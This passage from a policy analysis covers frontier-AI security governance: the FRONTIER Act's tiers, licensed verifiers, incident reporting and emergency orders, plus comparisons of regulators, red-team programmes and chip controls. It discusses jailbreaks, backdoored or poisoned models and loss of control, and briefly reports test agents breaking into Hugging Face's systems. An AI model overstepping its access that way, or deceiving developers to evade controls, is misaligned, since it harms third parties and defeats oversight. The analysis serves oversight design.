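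This is a serious objection, because someone with enough skill and time can probably jailbreak any leading model. The UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, some within hours. Hardly any model could stay on the market if the rule were that nobody may ever bypass a safeguard. If some failures are acceptable, a developer needs to know how many, for which requests and against how skilled an attacker. Without published limits, outsiders also can't tell whether officials treat competing companies alike.

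The government can publish a requirement but keep the details of the test secret, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers prepare for the exact prompts. It could announce, for example, that a model fails if an expert team finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons within 40 hours. FAR.AI's standard for safeguards already combines a public pass mark with some undisclosed attacks. The affected company should see enough of the evidence to fix the weakness and challenge a mistaken result.

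### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal for a federal law is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a much longer June draft that would have required licensed auditors to check every frontier-model developer with annual revenue above $500 million. The July bill reserves licensed verifiers for the very largest companies.

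The bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as California and divides developers into three tiers. The financial thresholds apply to the previous 36 months, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tier below.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No threshold | No threshold | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
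| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, have an annual compliance audit, register with the government |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to assess catastrophic risks continuously |

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules and license the verifiers. The official could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers train a dangerous model with fewer operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

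### What the bill asks on cybersecurity

Each large developer's framework would have to explain how the company provides "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". "Nonpublic" is clearer than California's "unreleased". The weights of the bank's assistant are nonpublic as long as they stay on the supplier's servers, even though customers use the model every day.

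The bill would also require the under secretary to issue minimum requirements for each part of the framework within 180 days of enactment. For weights, these could include signed checkpoints and two-person approval. California's law, by contrast, leaves the level of protection largely to the developer.

Like the state laws, though, the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention system prompts, poisoned training data or prompt injection. The list of topics for the regulations is a minimum, so the under secretary might be able to add system prompts, but a developer could argue that Congress chose to protect only weights. As in the state laws, jailbreaks are covered through the definition of catastrophic risk, which in this bill includes help with cyber weapons if that help is not publicly available. This definition covers a human hacker who uses a jailbroken model, while California's may not.

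The bill's reporting rule is much stronger than California's. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or stealing them, would be a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. The developer would have to report it within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe it had happened. In the example of the stolen $200 million, the developer would have to report the replaced weights even if nobody had yet traced the theft to those weights.

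The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists theft and access to weights but omits modification, which the bill's text includes.

As with the EU's deadlines, the 72 hours start only when the developer discovers the tampering. The reports would go to the government in confidence. The bill does not require the developer to warn customers, so the bank would still need a clause in its contract to make sure it heard about the attack.

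### Auditors and licensed verifiers

One of the two kinds of outside check in the FRONTIER Act is an annual compliance audit, in which a third party determines whether a large developer has substantially followed its own framework. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

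The second check would go further by having an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the under secretary, judge whether a very large developer's framework and practices were adequate. To get a license, an applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff. The under secretary would have to revoke the license if a model the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO could show that it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient repair that the developer had not made.

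An IVO would have a right of access to staff, systems, unredacted records and any other information it reasonably needed. This is much more access than OpenAI's assessors received under their November agreements. The developer could impose reasonable security rules to protect its trade secrets, but the IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access.

IVOs would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it was making the recommended repairs, and the IVO would have seven more days to say whether that was enough. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have to issue another report within a week. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment after an incident or a major change. These rules would help keep audits current when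 models change every few months.

The standard IVOs would apply is less satisfactory. They would ask whether a developer had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model was likely to bring $50 billion in benefits and had a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage would be $10 billion, so the model would pass a simple version of this test, even if signing its weights properly could halve the risk for a few million dollars.

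Experts could also disagree widely about both numbers. Nobody has reliable data on how often attackers succeed in planting backdoors in leading models, and the bill doesn't say how to value a model's benefits. The under secretary's regulations could set stricter minimum requirements for assessments. Without them, two competent IVOs could examine the same security measures and reach opposite conclusions.

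### Penalties and emergency orders

The penalty for breaking these rules would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Refusing an IVO access to the deployment logs for 30 days could cost a developer $30 million. The US Attorney General and the attorneys general of states that had opted in to receive the reports could sue.

A developer could be fined for not hiring an IVO, obstructing it or misleading the government about its findings. The bill doesn't list failing to meet the IVO's standard as a punishable violation, and it doesn't directly set a fine for leaving a weakness unrepaired. But the under secretary's rules could make some repairs mandatory, and a developer could be fined for breaking a promise in its framework.

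The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the secretary concluded that the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". If an IVO reached that conclusion first, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter.

A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a chance to respond and fix the problem beforehand, unless the danger was too urgent to wait. The developer could then ask for a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could bring up to ten years in prison.

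The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. To act against Anthropic's models on that ground again, the government would have to explain its reasons in writing and state the conditions for lifting the restriction. A successful jailbreak might not be enough, because the secretary would have to show that it created a present or impending risk of catastrophe. Officials could still act on other grounds under other laws.

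The FRONTIER Act only partly addresses the complaint about unpublished requirements. A final order would have to apply any methods the secretary had already published for judging such risks. But the act doesn't require the secretary to publish any, and a provisional order could be issued without a technical assessment. A developer could therefore still learn the standard only when it received the order.

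### What would happen to the state laws

Under section 9 of the bill, states could not impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure of catastrophic risks
- third-party audits
- incident reporting

Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, apply general laws and decide what their own agencies buy.

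The clause might allow states to set direct security requirements. For example, a state law requiring developers to sign their weights would not obviously be about disclosure, audits or incident reports. But if the state also required an outsider to check the signatures, the ban on audit requirements would apply.

Another, broader part of the June package would suspend for three years state laws on how companies build AI models, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan's office said this part would affect a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Those summaries are one of the few ways outsiders can learn what a model was trained on.

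The technology industry argues that companies need a single set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about how quickly companies would adopt AI.

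The argument is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. New York and Illinois based their laws largely on California's, and New York copied the California law's wording on weights. The laws still differ in some ways that affect developers, such as the deadlines for reporting incidents and the audits in Illinois, but a developer could meet the strictest version of each rule everywhere.

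Earlier attempts to override state AI laws have had little success. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected to such federal action.

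### Hugging Face and the November elections

Much of the political pressure in 2026 came from a July incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. No outsider had manipulated or directed them. Protecting the agents' weights from attackers would not have prevented the break-in, but better limits on what the agents could reach might have.

The incident shows how much depends on the definitions in reporting laws. In California, a developer has to report losing control of a model only if this causes death or bodily injury. It might also have to report a model that deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would require a report on any loss of control, though it doesn't define the term. This broader rule would also help with manipulation, which can look like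 a loss of control at first.

The elections on 3 November changed the bill's prospects. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, and that an NBC exit poll found AI and data centres strongly influenced more than half of voters. Democrats have said they will investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. A new bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members plans to help Congress respond when AI systems malfunction or attackers compromise them.

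On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill. The revised bill would make federal law a minimum, so states could keep or pass stricter rules. According to Lau and colleagues, it would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Attackers would have a particular reason to target such systems, because a backdoor in one could spread to the models it helped build.

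For manipulation in general, the change to state powers may matter more. A state could require an audit of who can change a deployed model's system prompt, even if Congress continued to regulate only weights. Developers would then have less of the uniformity they want.

Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. If the current Congress ends in January without passing the bill, supporters will have to reintroduce it. States may act first, because Democrats also won full control of six more state governments in November.

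## Which bodies should set requirements and which should check them

Overseeing AI security involves writing requirements, making them binding, checking whether companies meet them, deciding who is fit to do the checking, and punishing failure. These five jobs can be split among different bodies, and people who argue over whether government or industry should oversee AI security often have different jobs in mind. The FRONTIER Act would have one official write the detailed security rules and license the private bodies that check compliance, and would leave lawsuits to the attorneys general. Other proposals divide the work differently.

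### Five jobs for one requirement

Suppose a developer must sign every checkpoint of a model, and the developer's servers must refuse to load weights without a valid signature. The table shows three ways to assign the jobs of setting and checking this requirement for the bank's coding assistant.

| Job | Led by government | Through the bank's contract | Led by industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the requirement | NIST specifies how to sign checkpoints and protect the keys | The bank copies NIST's text into its contract | A committee of developers writes it |
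| Make it binding | Congress passes a law | The supplier signs the contract | Developers accept it when they join the group |
| Check it | Government inspectors try to load an unsigned copy on a test server | A security firm tries it | An outside auditor tries it |
| Approve the checkers | The regulator trains its own inspectors | An accreditation body vets the firm | A committee of the group vets auditors |
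| Punish failure | The regulator fines the supplier or suspends the model | The bank withholds payment or cancels | The group withdraws its certificate and says why |

The same technical text could appear in the bank's contract, an industry group's standard or a law, but each would bind different developers. The contract protects only the bank, and a smaller customer might not have the bargaining power to get the same terms. An industry group can bind only its members. A law could bind every developer, but Congress has to pass it.

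If nobody does one of the jobs, the others may achieve little. In June 2026, for example, the US government punished Anthropic without a published requirement. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes how officials forced Anthropic to take down its Mythos 5 model and Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. Anthropic said the cause was a narrow jailbreak that did not work on requests in general. It restored both models on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which the two sides made up the rules as they went along.

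### What worked in nuclear, chemical and health care security

Other industries have decades of experience setting and checking security requirements. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared the US security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, health records, the power grid, payment cards and government contractors. It examined who ran each regime, what the rules required, how companies were checked and what happened to those that fell short. It also included 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

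The study can't show which regime best stops attackers, because companies publish too little about their security. Its evidence is mostly about what gets companies to follow rules. Few of the interviewees worked at AI companies at the time.

A nuclear plant can't operate without a licence, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to suspend or revoke it gives operators a strong reason to comply. Operators report security events and performance figures, and the commission sends inspectors to plants with repeated or serious problems. It also estimates what a new rule will cost before imposing it.

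The chemical rules applied only to sites with certain quantities of dangerous chemicals. They listed 18 outcomes, such as deterring theft, and let each site choose how to achieve them. A university, for example, could secure the building where it kept its chemicals without fencing off the whole campus. Officials reviewed each site's plan and helped improve it. But they left their cybersecurity guidance unchanged for more than a decade, and some sites found it no longer applied to them. The programme's legal authority expired in 2023, so officials can no longer enforce the rules.

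In health care, the government at first relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The rules cover more than a million organisations, and at one point the government had 60 investigators, fewer than one for every 16,000 organisations. Frontier AI has only a few developers, so even a small regulator could visit all of them.

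Defence contractors also vouched for their own security until audits in 2019 found missing controls, including multifactor authentication. Many now need an independent assessment to win contracts. The power industry's standards were voluntary at first. Some companies didn't fully follow them, and the industry's own standards group asked Congress for the authority to enforce them. In the payment card industry, some scanning tools missed known weaknesses, so insecure companies received certificates.

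Mitch and colleagues conclude that a regime needs clear requirements, independent checks, a means of enforcement, and capable leadership with enough authority. They don't list approval of the checkers separately, but the payment card failures are a good reason to do so.

They then sketch four options for AI and rate them:

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
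| Government sets and enforces standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Government buys only from authorised developers | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry group certifies its members | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Companies regulate themselves, with government help | Low | Low | Light |

The ratings are judgements, and Mitch and colleagues don't name one arrangement as the best. They say strict government standards may be justified if policymakers believe frontier AI could eventually cause catastrophic harm, and lighter arrangements if they don't.

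The first option deals directly with manipulation. One sample requirement is that developers prevent sophisticated state attackers from stealing or tampering with weights. Developers of the largest models would face regular audits and simulated attacks by government teams. Fines for critical violations would start at $10 million, but Mitch and colleagues suggest capping a company's total fines at a share of annual revenue, such as 2%. A 2% cap would be lower than the minimum fine for any developer with annual revenue below $500 million. A start-up with a powerful model and few sales might therefore worry more about the regulator's power to halt its training runs than about fines.

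### Comparing the candidates

The table gives a rough comparison of the bodies that could do some of the five jobs. Independence here means independence from AI developers.

| Candidate | Expertise | Threat intelligence | Speed | Independence | Legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Strong | Mostly from their own systems | Fast | None | Only over themselves |
| Industry groups | Strong | What members share | Fairly fast | Weak | Over members, by agreement |
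| Formal standards bodies | Mixed | Little | Slow | Moderate | None, unless a law or contract adopts the standard |
| NIST and CAISI | Strong in standards and testing | Some, through other agencies | NIST slow, CAISI faster | Strong | Little |
| Cyber and intelligence agencies | Strong in cybersecurity | Best | Fast in a crisis | Strong | Limited over private developers |
| Dedicated regulator | Has to recruit it | Depends on other agencies | Slow to write rules | Strong if it resists lobbying | Strongest |
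| Licensed private verifiers | Potentially strong | Little | Fairly fast | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Comes from their licence |
| Insurers and government buyers | Have to hire it | Little, except for some agencies | Can act when a contract is due | Fairly strong | Through contracts |

The White House accord of September 2026 relies largely on developers' own controls. Developers have the money, skill and commercial incentive to protect their models. But a company that slows down to improve its security may fall behind one that doesn't, so each has a reason to do less if it expects the others to do less. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI now asks governments for binding rules that would require developers, companies that host models and those that build products on them to secure their systems. A large developer may hope to shape such rules in its own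 favour, but the request weakens the claim that voluntary promises are enough.

Industry groups are better suited to sharing information than to punishing members. In August, an alliance started by the chipmaker Nvidia proposed SAFE, a scheme for confidentially sharing reports of AI security incidents and near misses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, more than 120 organisations back the plan, and no single vendor could control the findings. Companies may admit more to a body that can't fine them, but SAFE also couldn't make a developer fix the problems it reports.

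The European Union relies on formal standards bodies to write the technical details of its AI Act's requirements. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, object that many of these details are choices about values, such as how much risk to accept in return for a more useful product. They want people who answer to voters to make those choices, not committees in which industry has a lot of influence.

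Banerjee and Aarne would have NIST write the standards for frontier developers, and OpenAI wants stronger public bodies to test models before release. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments and had voluntary agreements with all five major US developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But it had no permanent legal standing, and its staffing was exposed to politics. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as its director after four days, reportedly because White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic.

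Intelligence agencies know most about what hostile states are attempting, but much of that knowledge is secret. Hersman proposes a centre where the government and AI companies could pool information about threats. The main objection to involving these agencies is that one that also spies on foreign computers may prefer to exploit a software flaw than reveal it. They could advise on requirements and imitate attackers in tests, but would be less suitable for audits whose conclusions the bank needs to read.

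*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) argues for direct government control. NIST, the national laboratories and several security and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards for each. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. The strongest objection is that government may lack the expertise to keep such rules current, as happened with the chemical sites. The plan also allows six months to publish the hazard levels, while NIST has spent 21 months on its Cyber AI Profile without finishing it. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a tampered coding assistant might not qualify unless someone could use it for a large attack.

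Government buyers can demand better security without a new law. Brundage and colleagues want them to require audits, with stricter terms for health and defence. They also want suppliers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. An insurer could then charge more, or refuse cover, if a developer didn't sign its checkpoints. But insurers have hardly any past cases of model tampering to estimate losses from, so a low premium would be weak evidence of good security. Insurers whose policies exclude AI risks have no reason to check a developer's model security.

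Procurement has a different weakness, because a developer that finds the terms too strict can give up the contract. The terms can also be impossible to meet. In the purchasing scheme that Mitch and colleagues outline, a model handling secret data would need protection equivalent to SL5, and one handling law enforcement data SL4. If leading developers are roughly at SL3, the government couldn't yet authorise any of their models for either use.

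### Competing verifiers

Hadfield and Clark propose a system that keeps value judgements with government but gets technical skill from the market. The government sets an outcome and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve it. Companies have to buy the services of one of these regulators, and the government audits the regulators' results. Clark works for Anthropic, which would be subject to this system.

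For the coding assistant, the outcome might be that nobody can change a deployed model alone. One private regulator might inspect approval records every month, while another builds software that monitors the servers continuously. If the second method costs less and catches more, developers should switch to it, and the first regulator will have to improve. Hadfield and Clark doubt that public agencies would develop such tools themselves.

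*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary version. Certified developers would receive legal protection, known as a safe harbour, which the private body could take away if they broke its rules. Developers with the worst security might not seek certification. If the protection covered claims by customers, the bank could also lose the chance to sue a certified supplier.

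The non-profit Fathom, which says it takes no corporate donations, has promoted independent verifiers in several states and supports the FRONTIER Act. Fathom argues that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules and that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods while applying the same public standard.

One objection is that developers will choose the most lenient verifier. Fathom responds that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice. That threat deters leniency only if the verifier is likely enough to lose its licence. For example, if leniency brought a verifier $5 million a year in extra fees and losing its licence would cost it $40 million, leniency would be profitable unless the yearly chance of losing the licence was at least 12.5%. A backdoor can stay hidden for years, so a government that waited for disasters might rarely have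 grounds to revoke a licence.

The government could test the verifiers instead, for example by giving each one a copy of the same system with several hidden weaknesses and comparing what they found. Independent researchers exposed the faulty payment card scanners by testing them. The government would need its own experts to design such tests, so licensing would reduce its need for technical staff but not remove it. It would also be harder to threaten to revoke a license if there were only two or three verifiers, because their clients might have nowhere else to go.

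Even Fathom thinks the bill relies too much on late intervention and wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

### The case against early mandates

Opponents of early mandates can point out that the science is unsettled. The government-run schemes that Mitch and colleagues describe would draw on NIST standards for AI security "when developed", and NIST has not yet written its overlay for AI developers. A law passed today could lock companies into poor methods of detecting poisoned data, because no reliable test exists. The argument is much weaker against requiring signed checkpoints, which legislators could do now while they wait for better evidence on backdoor scanners.

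Mandates can also keep small companies out of a market. Many small firms, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, say that security rules make it hard for them to enter defence contracting. The illustrative thresholds in the RAND study show how this could happen in AI. Developers of models in its lowest tier, those trained with fewer than 10^23 operations, would have to register them and meet baseline standards. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 at about 2 × 10^21 operations. Read literally, the tier would include GPT-2 and even smaller models.

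A threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt nearly all small firms. Belfield expects compliance to cost only a small fraction of what a developer spends on a model of that size. Delay could still matter to a large developer if its foreign competitors had no similar rules.

Another worry, raised by a security expert who spoke to Mitch and colleagues, is that organisations under rigid rules may meet the listed requirements and assume they are secure. But in the health care and defence cases, companies failed to meet even the requirements, and the government found out only when it sent auditors. These cases support independent checks more than they count against mandates.

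### Red teams, voluntary frameworks and shared warnings

Banerjee and Aarne propose a middle course in which government mostly helps companies, with little compulsion. Their most ambitious idea is a programme of red teams, groups that imitate attackers. Intelligence agencies would try to break into a developer's systems. Private specialists, starting with various levels of access, would then try to corrupt a model on separate test equipment. Banerjee and Aarne cite a 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency team, using only publicly available tools, exposed serious weaknesses in military networks and infrastructure. The findings led to the formation of what became US Cyber Command.

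One or two companies would volunteer in the first year and two or three more in the second. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for developers with large federal contracts and for those the government designates as critical infrastructure.

This is probably the most useful of their proposals, because a team that steals a signing key proves there is a weakness that reading a policy document might not reveal. It has limits, though. Banerjee and Aarne want to separate the two kinds of attack because few people are skilled at both, but CAISI's success against ChatGPT Agent came from combining them. They are also unsure how to simulate the poisoning of pre-training data, since later training might remove the effect. The results would be classified, with only anonymised lessons shared among the companies, so the bank wouldn't learn how its supplier had done.

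NIST's voluntary frameworks would give developers and government buyers a common benchmark. They don't require audits, which makes them quicker to introduce, but the health care and defence cases suggest that many companies would overstate their compliance. Buyers could fix this by writing NIST's text into their purchasing contracts and requiring an outside check.

Banerjee and Aarne's third proposal is a centre where developers, data centre operators and security agencies would exchange warnings. If one developer found poisoned documents in its training data, the others could search for the same documents before their next training run. Companies may hesitate to share such details with competitors for fear of breaking antitrust law, so Banerjee and Aarne want explicit legal protection for this sharing.

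The White House has since set up a similar but narrower group. According to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, it brings AI developers, including those of open-source models, together with providers of essential services to share software vulnerabilities that advanced AI has found. The article doesn't mention attacks on the models themselves, which are the main focus of the centre that Banerjee and Aarne propose.

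### Foreign developers and open-weight models

A government can require signed checkpoints from any developer that sells in its market, wherever the developer is based. Hadfield and Clark think private regulators could make this easier by getting licences in several countries. If the United States and Japan recognised each other's standards, a verifier could test a developer once for both. Countries with different requirements would have to pay for separate checks or do the work themselves.

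Governments have little power over a foreign developer that publishes its weights for free and has no local business. They would instead have to regulate the companies that host the model or build products on it, and OpenAI's proposal includes such companies. An American cloud company offering a Chinese open-weight model could be required to verify the developer's signature, scan the model for backdoors, and sign any version it modifies.

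Belfield suggests using the supply of advanced chips to apply rules to AI developers. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and countries without certified rules couldn't import the chips. Many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, so a few governments could enforce the restriction. Countries that complied would get hardware they could hardly obtain elsewhere.

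The plan depends on the most advanced training continuing to need huge concentrations of chips. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would make much less sense if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread training across many sites. He also expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. The United States already restricts chip exports to China, so threatening to withhold chips would add little pressure unless the United States was willing to sell China more if it complied.

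Chip controls also do nothing about weights that people have already downloaded. If the bank ran such a model on its own computers, it would have to check the signature, test for backdoors and restrict the model's permissions itself.
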